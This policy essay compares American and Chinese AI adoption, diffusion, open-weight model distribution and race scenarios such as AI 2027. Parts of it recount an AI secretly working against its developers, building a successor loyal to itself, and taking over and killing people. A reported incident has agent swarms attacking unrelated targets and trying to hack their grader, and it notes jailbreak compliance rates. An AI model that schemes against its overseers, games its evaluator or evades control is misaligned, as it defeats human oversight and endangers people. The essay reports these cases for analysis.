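China has more AI users than the United States by either count because it has more people. Microsoft's usage shares imply about 160 million users in China and 69 million in the United States. CNNIC's figure for China is 700 million, more than four times as high. CNNIC also counts children and pensioners, who make up roughly 430 million of China's 1.4 billion people, but the gap would remain even if all of them used AI.

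Microsoft's estimate for China is probably much too low. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that its coverage is limited in parts of China. According to The Decoder, Microsoft also put DeepSeek's share of the Chinese market at 89 percent, which leaves only 11 percent for Alibaba, ByteDance and dozens of other developers. Microsoft found that Chinese use grew by only 0.1 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, the smallest rise of any economy in its data. However, CNNIC counted about 100 million new users in the first half of the year, and adoption is unlikely to have nearly stopped in a country that was promoting AI so heavily.

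CNNIC's figure deserves caution too, because CNNIC is a state agency measuring progress on a state priority, and someone who asks a chatbot one question may count as a user. Most of the reported use is light. *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that 76 percent of users have AI answer questions, while 32.5 percent, still about 230 million people, use it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides.

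So the true share in China is probably well above 16 percent. It is unclear whether it exceeds the American share, because Microsoft undercounts Americans too by leaving out AI features built into other software, such as office programs.

### Ding's diffusion deficit

In 2023, Ding told the Senate that China had a "diffusion deficit," meaning it was much better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy. He expected a country with such a deficit to have more trouble sustaining its rise than its patents and research papers suggest.

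To measure the deficit, he sorted the indicators in the World Intellectual Property Organization's 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The innovation group included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies, and the diffusion group included the strength of the links between businesses and universities. He averaged each country's world rank within each group. China's average rank for innovation was 13.8, close to the American 11.9, but for diffusion it was 47.2, compared with 26.9 for the United States.

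The method is simple and easy to check, but it has two weaknesses. Ranks don't show distances, so 20 places may separate countries that are nearly equal or very far apart. Ding also chose which indicators belong in which group.

In Ding's comparison of cloud computing, more than 85 percent of American firms, on average, had adopted the cloud in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. Firms that already keep their data and software in the cloud can add AI without buying servers. He also counted the universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 there were 159 in the United States and 29 in China, which suggested that China would have trouble training enough AI engineers.

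Newer data contradict part of this argument. Ding had listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms were slow to adopt. By 2024 China had more than five times as many factory robots in operation as the United States, or about a quarter more per person. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use no modern AI, but the factories that own them have engineers who know how to automate. According to People's Daily, more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers used AI by June 2026, although "AI" here could mean anything from a language model to a camera that detects scratches on products.

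CNNIC's count of 700 million users, even if accurate, is consistent with Ding's argument. He had named consumer services such as mobile payments as an exception to the deficit, and asking a chatbot questions is much closer to paying by phone than to redesigning an insurance office. CSIS still describes Chinese cloud adoption as relatively low, and notes that Google, Microsoft and Amazon together have more than half of the global cloud infrastructure market.

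China has also narrowed the gap in innovation. Ding told the Senate that China was "years, not months" behind in language models, and it is now months behind. If China's innovation has improved faster than its adoption, its diffusion deficit has grown.

China therefore seems to have caught up on AI adoption in factories and never to have been far behind in consumer apps. It probably still lags in offices and services, where it uses less cloud computing, but the evidence for that is old and thin. The United States lags other countries too. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes it as first in AI innovation but only 21st in adoption.

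### Chinese models abroad

China's lead in global distribution looks clearer, at least when measured by derivatives and downloads. A derivative is a new model made by altering an existing one, for example by training it on medical records. Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models, hosts more than 150,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, compared with 83,000 of Google's, according to Munga's 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. In late 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on the site came from Chinese laboratories, according to the USCC's March paper, as reported by longform.social.

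Token counts show a similar pattern. CNNIC noted that the six most used models on one global ranking were all Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026).

These numbers show that developers like Chinese models, but they don't measure how much work the models do. One enthusiast can upload dozens of derivatives that nobody uses. A download counts the same whether a hospital runs the model for years or a student deletes it the same day. Rankings such as OpenRouter's cover developers who buy through a shared service and leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

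Munga's study is more helpful because it examines why African developers choose these models. They can download an open-weight model, adapt it to local languages and run it on their own machines without paying for each use. Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model, is built on Qwen 3, but its developer switched to Gemma, Google's open-weight family, for newer work. Gemma's smaller models cost about the same to train but need less computing power to run. They also fit on phones and can be trained to handle speech, which matters where many people can't read well.

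Munga concludes that developers choose Chinese models for what they offer, not because they favor China, and might choose differently if American companies offered something competitive. One developer is a small sample, but the case shows that a user can leave Qwen without much trouble, which should worry Beijing.

American models also gain users abroad when they improve. The share of working-age South Koreans using AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 37.1 percent in early 2026. Microsoft attributes much of the early increase to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models, and saw a similar pattern in Japan. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, but its explanation is plausible and supports Anthropic's view that a lead at the frontier brings customers. South Korea and Japan are rich countries, though, where people can afford a subscription.

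Most potential users have not yet adopted generative AI. In early 2026, 15.4 percent of working-age people in the Global South used it, compared with 27.5 percent in the Global North, and the gap was growing. Microsoft blames poor access to electricity and the internet, and a lack of digital skills. A free model solves none of these problems, so the first country to help with them might win more users than the one with the cheapest model.

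### American companies that use Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that such use was already widespread and hard to track. Companies chose the models because they were cheap, easy to customize and close to the frontier. The committees found no American open-weight model that could compete on both price and performance.

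The committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They called these cases "illustrative, not exhaustive," according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), so their report can't show how common the practice is.

Businesses can build a model deeply into their operations. Airbnb runs customized Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

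The chairmen compare this to Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecom equipment makers. A House committee warned about them in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked. Removing it took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

The comparison with Huawei is a fair warning about how habits form, but it is less useful for predicting the cost of replacement. Someone had to climb a tower to replace a Huawei antenna, while a company can replace a model by changing software and testing the result. Six months is a long time for one system, but the work is still a software project. Huawei also earned money from every antenna it sold, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid Chinese developers nothing.

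It is also unclear how many customers care mainly about price. Appel and colleagues examined how businesses used Claude in 2025 and found that they were only weakly sensitive to price, and that the most common tasks tended to be more expensive. But these businesses had already chosen a costly closed model, so the data left out the most price-sensitive businesses. Companies may well use both cheap and expensive models, with a cheap one summarizing phone calls and an expensive one writing code.

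### What a free user is worth

Chinese developers earn little when someone downloads their models, while American companies earn far more from AI overall. When Airbnb runs Qwen on rented American servers, it pays the owner of the servers. Chinese developers may later sell such users cloud services or better closed models, and the House committees believe they have already begun to. But they would have to compete for customers who are used to getting models for free.

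The supplier doesn't automatically get data either. People who use DeepSeek's own app send their questions to DeepSeek, but a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send anything to China. In its March paper, the USCC argues that China gains from industrial data. It expects open models to let China collect such data "at pace and scale" with less need for advanced chips, as quoted by longform.social. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, the commission says data from factories, logistics networks and robots helps improve the models. This is a good argument for adoption within China, where most of these factories are, but a download in Nairobi or San Francisco adds little to it.

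A widely used model could also set technical standards. Engineers learn its quirks and build tools around it, which gives the company that made it some influence over what comes next. They also publish many of the models they adapt from it, so Alibaba can study thousands of improvements for free. But the Ugandan developer's switch to Gemma suggests that engineers' attachment to a familiar model is fairly weak.

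The best reason to doubt that open-weight use brings any power is that the supplier gives up control of the model. Washington was able to cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5 in one evening in June 2026 because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. Beijing can't do that to Airbnb, which has its own copy of Qwen and can run it for as long as it likes. Users like open-weight models partly because of this independence, so the models would lose much of their appeal if a Chinese developer found a way to make users dependent.

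One good reply is that a copy ages quickly, so a user who wants next year's model still depends on the developer to release it. China's leverage would then be the threat to stop releasing new models, which would work only if nobody else offered a good one. The other good reply is that a model could contain something harmful. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss. A hidden flaw in a model that writes code for thousands of companies would be very useful to an intelligence agency, but that power would come from sabotage, and one discovered case could drive customers away from all Chinese models.

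China may benefit more from the revenue its competitors lose than from what it earns. OpenAI and Anthropic don't get paid for the support cases that Airbnb gives to Qwen, and American developers spend their revenue on chips for the next model. If free models took over most routine work, they could slow American progress at the frontier without earning China anything. So far the loss looks modest, since Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year.

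## How the choice of prize changes race scenarios

No country leads in models, computing power, factory automation and open-weight downloads all at once. Yet scenarios of the AI race tend to end with one winner, because scenario writers decide beforehand which lead counts, usually without arguing for their choice. We can test how much a scenario depends on that choice by changing the prize, keeping the rest of the story the same and checking which events still follow.

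### What the countries in *AI 2027* race for

The best-known scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025). The group, which includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the scenario, two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, race to automate AI research, because the first to do so can develop everything else sooner.

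The scenario tracks the race with a multiplier on each company's progress in algorithms, so a company with a multiplier of 10 makes ten months' worth of ordinary progress in one month. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August. DeepCent is then only two months behind, but at those speeds OpenBrain makes roughly two to four years' worth of ordinary progress in two months.

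In AI 2027, China starts with a different goal. Its leader distrusts software companies and would rather invest in manufacturing. In mid-2026 he gives in to the hawks in his party, nationalizes AI research and starts gathering chips at a huge site next to a nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the parameters of OpenBrain's model Agent-2. AI 2027 therefore includes a China that puts factories first, and the race begins in earnest only after its leader abandons that policy.

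The scenario was right about the size of the gap. It put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, and CAISI measured the same gap for GLM-5.2. But it has so far been wrong about what Beijing wants, since the real Chinese government has made no concerted attempt to centralize computing power and has discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200.

### Two endings from one small lead

The story splits in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety team has found signs that Agent-4, which does most of the company's research, is secretly working against it. The team wants to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind.

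In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's executives ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" Within months Agent-5 is advising the cabinet and the generals. In 2028 it runs new industrial zones that produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. The American and Chinese AI systems then design a peace treaty that secretly serves both systems, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

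In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up. But the president has forced OpenBrain's American rivals to sell it most of their chips. OpenBrain now has half of the world's AI computing power, five times as much as DeepCent, and slowly regains the lead. In July 2028 the stronger American AI strikes a deal with the Chinese one, which betrays its own government. An AI-assisted coup ends Communist Party rule around 2030.

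Both endings of AI 2027 require a lead that is decisive and very short. If the lead were not decisive, OpenBrain could stop because losing it would not matter much. With a two-year lead, OpenBrain could stop for six months and still be ahead. The authors don't recommend either ending, although they think slowing down is the better choice.

### What the authors have revised

Most of the revisions concern dates. When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. The estimates then moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late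 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than the group expected. By August, the group's estimates were slightly earlier still, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

The largest change came in November 2026, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR's central estimates were that the pace had doubled and that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Together, these imply a speedup from AI of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this five months ahead of the scenario in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now all think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The speedup estimate depends heavily on METR's 80 percent figure. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues,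 the same formula gives a speedup below about 1.4.

The AI Futures Project has also published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposed method as a "verified slowdown," with several companies in several countries advancing slowly and in the open. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the plan as using the extra decade to make AI safe and spread its power widely. The countries in *AI 2040* can therefore keep adopting AI while they hold back the frontier. In *AI 2027*, the frontier and adoption advance together because every better model quickly goes into use.

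### Replaying *AI 2027* with slow adoption and easy copying

Suppose AI research speeds up exactly as in the story and Agent-4 still turns against its makers, but two other things change. DeepCent can match each new OpenBrain system within weeks because methods and parameters keep leaking. AI also spreads outside the AI companies as slowly as electricity did.

The committee then loses its main argument for continuing, that a pause could give China "control over the future." If DeepCent mostly copies, it has little new to copy while OpenBrain is paused. If DeepCent does its own research and pulls ahead, OpenBrain may be able to copy in return, and neither country could do much with a few months' lead anyway. The committee could still vote 6 to 4 to continue, because its members would lose power by slowing down.

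China also becomes less likely to offer a pause. Its leader makes the offer partly because he expects that a far better American AI could bring down his government. If the American armed forces needed a decade to put such a system to work, he could wait. His own experts have also convinced him that AI systems may be pursuing hidden goals, and that reason for a pause would remain. A less decisive prize removes much of the American reason to refuse a deal and some of the Chinese reason to want one.

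The takeover in the story could not happen by 2030. If 10 percent of firms and public agencies use AI seriously in December 2027, the share reaches only 14 percent by mid-2030 on the slow logistic curve (k = 0.15), and only 51 percent even on the fast one (k = 0.9). The AI kills people only after it has enough robots to do without them, because with few robots it would soon have nobody to repair its power stations or make its chips.

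Much of the danger remains, however. Agent-4's hidden goals come from its training, which slow adoption doesn't change. OpenBrain puts each model to work immediately, so Agent-4 would still run the company's security and design its own successor. It could still hack other computers. Easy copying makes this worse, because whoever copies Agent-4's parameters also gets its goals. Slow adoption would mainly give people years instead of months to notice that something was wrong.

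A possible reply is that Agent-5, the AI in AI 2027, doesn't wait for people to work out how to use it. It designs products, lobbies officials and tells factory workers through their phones and glasses exactly what to build. This is convincing for office software but weaker for anything that needs machinery or a permit. Even in the scenario's race ending, new medicines move through the American drug regulator at an "excruciatingly slow" speed, though faster than ever before.

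Easy copying also changes the slowdown ending. OpenBrain can no longer use its chips to regain a lasting lead in models, because DeepCent soon copies each new one. OpenBrain can still run five times as many copies as DeepCent, so the United States keeps an advantage in the amount of work its AI can do. The American AI would be in a weaker position in the negotiations, and China's AI would have less reason to betray its government. The coup in China doesn't follow without that betrayal.

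China might come out ahead if factories were the prize. In the scenario, a fully automated robot economy would double about once a year. At that rate, a country that started with five times as many robots as its rival would be more than two years ahead, and China had about five times as many factory robots as the United States in 2024. The comparison is rough, because today's robots can't build a robot economy and a superintelligent AI might design much better ones, but a two-year industrial lead would still matter in a scenario whose outcome depends on two months.

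### Eight worlds from three questions

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) try to make such assumptions explicit. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman is a law student who previously built AI systems for the government. In their essay, published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026, they ask three questions, each with two possible answers.

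- **How far will AI progress go?** AI may reach superintelligence and improve itself, or it may stay "bounded and jagged," meaning very good at some things, poor at others and subject to limits for a long time.
- **How hard is it to catch up?** Rivals may copy breakthroughs quickly through theft, distillation or clever training on older chips. Or they may need hardware, data and expertise that are much harder to copy than a model.
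- **Is China racing to the frontier?** Beijing may be paying for huge training runs, or it may be concentrating on adoption and planning to imitate later.

The answers combine into eight worlds. Sullivan and Feldman give policy advice for each but don't always name a single prize, so the prizes in the table are an interpretation of their advice.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main prize | Advised American policy |
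|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Reaching the frontier first | Consider a new Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as possible; discuss loss of control with China |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Using a secure frontier lead well | Protect the lead; slow down for safety; give allies selective access |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Resilience, with a place at the frontier | Keep racing, but for defense; strengthen cyber and biological defenses; keep AI from rogue states |
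| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief frontier lead, then global distribution | Use the lead to build defenses or block others; invest in robotics; spread American systems |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Steady innovation and wide use | Fund research for the long term; push adoption at home and in the armed forces; sell abroad early |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Broad prosperity | Concentrate on safety, medicine and education; offer partners access but keep critical parts at home |
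| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Global distribution | Make distribution a pillar of foreign policy; pay for data centers abroad; open or license safe models |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Global distribution | Make American and allied systems the world's default; let expected sales guide investment |

World One is a sprint because all three answers make being first more important. Superintelligence makes a lead valuable, the difficulty of copying makes it last, and China, which is racing, could take it. If China isn't racing, as in World Two, the United States has time to be careful. If copying is easy, as in World Three, the lead soon disappears, and the country's defenses matter more than its place in the race.

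In Worlds Seven and Eight, a country gains little by inventing something first, because a breakthrough doesn't lead to runaway progress and rivals soon have it too. A country can still gain by getting its systems into use before its rivals do, since customers who have built on them may stay. Sullivan and Feldman compare World Eight to the contest over 5G mobile networks, which depended on deployment and scale. The race is more intense in World Seven, because China is also trying to innovate and could threaten American security if it got ahead.

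Sullivan and Feldman's advice on export controls depends heavily on the world. In World One, they want controls to be as strict as possible. In World Seven, controls bring less benefit and in extreme cases could hurt American efforts to spread technology abroad.

The framework has two weaknesses. Sullivan and Feldman mostly use "diffusion" to mean global distribution, and although they recommend domestic adoption in World Five, none of their three questions is about how quickly a country can put AI to use. World One would look very different if the winner needed thirty years to spread superintelligence through its economy. A fourth question about the speed of adoption would double the number of worlds to sixteen, which may be why they left it out. But Ding and Anthropic disagree most about that question.

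The three answers also depend on one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 60 percent, and the chances that AI is hard to copy and that China is racing at 50 percent each. If the three are independent, World One has a probability of 15 percent. But if China races in 90 percent of the cases where superintelligence is possible, World One rises to 27 percent, while Worlds Two and Four fall from 15 percent to 3 percent each.

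Sullivan and Feldman want policymakers to choose the most likely world as a base case and then hedge against the worst ones. That is good advice, but an official who treats the answers as independent of one another will spend too much time planning for a superintelligent future in which China stays out of the race.

### What 2026 says about the first question

The evidence of 2026 makes superintelligence more likely than it seemed when the essay came out in January. Several forecasters besides Lifland and his colleagues now expect it sooner than they did. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published in Defense One, that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take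 over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

These forecasts are less independent than they look. Mowshowitz presents them as reactions to METR's report, so if METR overestimated how much AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, several may be wrong for the same reason. He also devotes a section to the many skeptics. AI is still much better at some tasks than others, as its uneven progress in TasteVal shows. The evidence favors the worlds with superintelligence but doesn't rule out the others.

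Faster progress also changes the second question, because it can make catching up hard even if the follower doesn't slow down. Chinese models have mostly been four to seven months behind, a gap that looks easy to close at the usual pace. At the 25-fold speed of *AI 2027*, a six-month lag would amount to more than twelve years of ordinary progress in algorithms. That lag might be decisive in World One, but it would be a nuisance in World Seven.

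Late 2026 looks most like World Four, in which superintelligence is possible, copying is fairly easy and China isn't racing. The Chinese government still puts adoption first. World Four is probably unstable. If Beijing starts to race, the situation becomes World Three, or World One if progress also speeds up so much that a delay of a few months can't be made up. Worlds Seven and Eight require AI progress to level off, which it did not do in 2026.

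### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic describes only two futures. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes a large advance, China can't match it until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, Chinese companies sell to a few autocracies, and Washington can use its advantage to press Beijing to cooperate on safety.

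In the second future, the United States has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing's AI Plus plan has worked, so China gets more out of slightly weaker models in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have broken into more critical infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba data centers serve much of the Global South with cheap models that are good enough.

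Adoption therefore decides the second ending, although the paper ranks intelligence first. In this bad future, China lags by a few months, roughly the gap researchers measured in 2026, so the frontier looks much as it does now. The biggest change is how widely China uses its models at home and sells them abroad. If China had the same models but adopted them slowly, it would not overtake the United States economically. It could still become more dangerous in hacking and surveillance, which require only a few state agencies to adopt the models.

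Anthropic can answer that chip controls also slow adoption in the countries they target, which is a good reason to support them even if adoption is the prize. But the paper's policy list covers only chips, distillation and exports of American AI. It includes no measure to help American firms or public agencies use AI, even though Anthropic names faster adoption in democracies as part of how to reach the first future.

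Ding argues that China would not win on adoption even if its models were nearly as good as American ones. In ChinAI, he cites his forthcoming paper, which finds that China is well behind the United States in sharing technologies, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the armed forces. If he is right, nearly equal models would not be enough to produce Anthropic's second ending.

Ding also objects that the paper offers only two scenarios, democratic AI under American leadership and a world shaped by authoritarian AI. He shares the concern about surveillance but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace to repression spreading around the world. He compares this reasoning to the old belief that the internet would make countries democratic. He quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who doubt that Chinese-style internet infrastructure would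 increase repression under governments that are not already authoritarian.

Anthropic uses two extreme, hypothetical scenarios to illustrate the effects of policy, which is legitimate. Ding's objection is stronger against the way the scenarios combine different kinds of lead. In one, the United States leads in models, adoption and distribution, and in the other it keeps only a slim lead in models. Because all three change together, a reader can't tell which one matters. Anthropic would need at least two more scenarios to separate their effects, one with a long American lead in models but poor American adoption, and one with near parity in models but poor Chinese adoption. Ding writes that sketching several more likely scenarios would be useful but that he lacked the time.

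### Endings without a single winner

In *AI 2027*, a few numbers describe most of what matters about each country, chiefly its research multiplier and its distance from the frontier in months. A scenario built this way can show a country ahead, level or behind, but it is less suited to showing a world in which each country leads at something different.

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, OpenBrain no longer dominates the American industry. It is the first to use a faster way of reasoning that people can't read, and a rival called NeuroMorph quickly follows. A third company, Elaris Labs, tries similar methods but prefers to keep its model's reasoning readable, because it values its reputation for reliability. This is more realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic are close together. But the American companies that share the lead are all racing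 for the same prize, and none of them tries to win by having the second-best model and the most customers.

Kahl expects the United States and China to split the lead, with American firms ahead in the most advanced AI services and Chinese firms ahead in cheap technology and machines. In the robot economy of *AI 2027*, that split might give the United States the best designs and China the factories that could build them fastest. Neither country would have won, and each would need something from the other and could threaten to withhold it. That could lead them to trade, or to spend heavily on doing everything at home.

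A leader could also fail to use its models. *AI 2027* includes several possible causes. OpenBrain keeps its strongest models to itself for most of 2027, the Pentagon's buying rules slow it down in 2026, and only 25 percent of the public approves of the company in July 2027. In the race ending, none of these delays deployment for long. But voters could elect a Congress that blocked deployment, or a government could cut off foreign customers, as Washington did for a few weeks in June 2026. If a leader used AI a tenth as much as its rival, a two-year lead would make up the difference only if AI's usefulness doubled about every seven months or faster.

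The summary of *AI 2027* gives three possible outcomes of a race to superintelligence: "war, a deal, or effective surrender." The list is reasonable if the leader can soon turn its models into an overwhelming military advantage, because its rival has to act before that happens. If the leader needs ten years to do that, the rival can keep building factories, copying models and training engineers.

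## Whether an adoption race makes safety and cooperation easier

A country that can accept second place has less reason to take risks to come first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

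### A race in which safety costs speed

Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own safe success at 1, another team's at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity," but a team can have a high e without hating anyone if it would lose a lot by coming second.

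Suppose Arlia and Brevia know each other's capability level, and Arlia's is higher by Δ. Arlia chooses a safety level s, and Brevia has two options.

- **Stay behind.** Arlia wins, and its AI works with probability s. Brevia can expect s(1 − e).
- **Undercut.** Brevia makes up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions than Arlia. To win, its safety level has to be just below s − Δ, so it can expect about s − Δ.

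Brevia will undercut only if s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. Arlia wants to be as safe as it can without tempting Brevia to do this, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, Arlia's safety level is 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 percent. If Brevia loses less by coming second, so that e falls to 0.25, and everyone's skill stays the same, Arlia's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster drops to 20 percent. With e still at 0.8, Arlia would need a lead of 0.64 to be equally safe, more than three times its lead of 0.2.

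An adoption race should lower e. When the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage, the runner-up loses nearly everything, so e is close to 1. The runner-up loses much less when the prize is domestic adoption, because Brevia can still use a copied model at home. A race for global distribution falls somewhere in between.

The gap that matters in the model is between the top two teams, even if both are in the same country. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack within a month, so even a two-year American lead over China would not give Anthropic much more room to be careful. Companies also have more to lose than countries, because a company that loses its customers may go bankrupt, while a country with the second-best AI industry can still prosper.

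### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that skill counts for more and cutting corners for less, which lowers the risk. With two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know about capabilities | e = 0.8 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
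| Nothing, even about their own | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own | 63% | 47% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 23% |

A lower e helps in every case. Having fewer teams usually helps too, since with five teams who know everything the risks are 79 and 45 percent. But knowledge adds danger, because a team takes more risks when it knows that it is weak or that a rival is close behind.

This result is awkward for governments that want to build trust by comparing their best models. But it applies only to knowledge of capabilities, not to reports about accidents or safeguards. Developers also publish test scores whenever they release a model, so governments can't choose the safest row of the table anyway.

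### The dangers of racing to deploy

In the model, the race ends when one team builds its AI, and only that team's precautions matter. An adoption race doesn't end that way, and anyone who uses AI can cause harm. If 1,000 companies each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident would be 63 percent. Most accidents would be far smaller than the disaster in the model, and people could learn from them, which is an advantage of an adoption race as long as the accidents stay small.

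The harms may not stay small if companies give weakly tested agents access to real systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" evaluating them. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

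A grader was evaluating the agents, so this seems to have happened in training or testing and is not an example of reckless adoption. But a company that adopts agents quickly gives them access to its email, code and payments on purpose, and it usually has fewer security experts than OpenAI.

Fast adoption also makes organizations depend on a system before anyone has observed it for long. DoorDash thought it might need six months to replace one embedded model. If investigators found a dangerous flaw in a model that thousands of hospitals depended on, the government might have to choose between leaving the flaw in place and shutting down the hospitals' software. Companies can reduce this danger by keeping a second model ready, but that costs money, and a company in a hurry is likely to skip it.

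Open-weight models are a further danger, because nobody can recall them. A user can remove a model's safeguards and then use it for hacking or for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which an older DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and a laboratory may test more than it publishes, but the difference between 94 and 8 percent is too large to dismiss.

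A lower e doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse, because companies that accept second place at the frontier often release their models' weights for free to win users. This helps people who couldn't otherwise afford AI, and the risk is small as long as the models can't do much damage. Once an open-weight model can build complete attacks on its own, as GLM-5.3 can, each release also gives criminals that ability.

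### Whether customers reward safety

The best reply is that people adopt what they trust. A hospital that can't rely on a model won't use it in patient care, so a developer that wants hospitals as customers has to make the model reliable. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the Oxford model, similarly argued that developers have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world.

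We can add this to the model by supposing that customers' trust makes up for a share b of the speed lost to safety, so that a team's score is c − (1 − b)s. Brevia must then cut its safety further to overtake Arlia, and Arlia can maintain a safety level of Δ/((1 − b)e), up to 1. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, raising b from 0 to 0.5 doubles Arlia's safety level from 0.25 to 0.5. If b reaches 1, safety no longer lowers a team's score, and every team will choose the maximum safety level.

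In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a version of this the "Race to the Top." Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of a responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then nearly always become more interested in it. Customers sometimes have the same effect. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

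The essayist Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the effect is real but thinks it comes with too much harm. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that its own safety practices are still far from good enough. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits care about.

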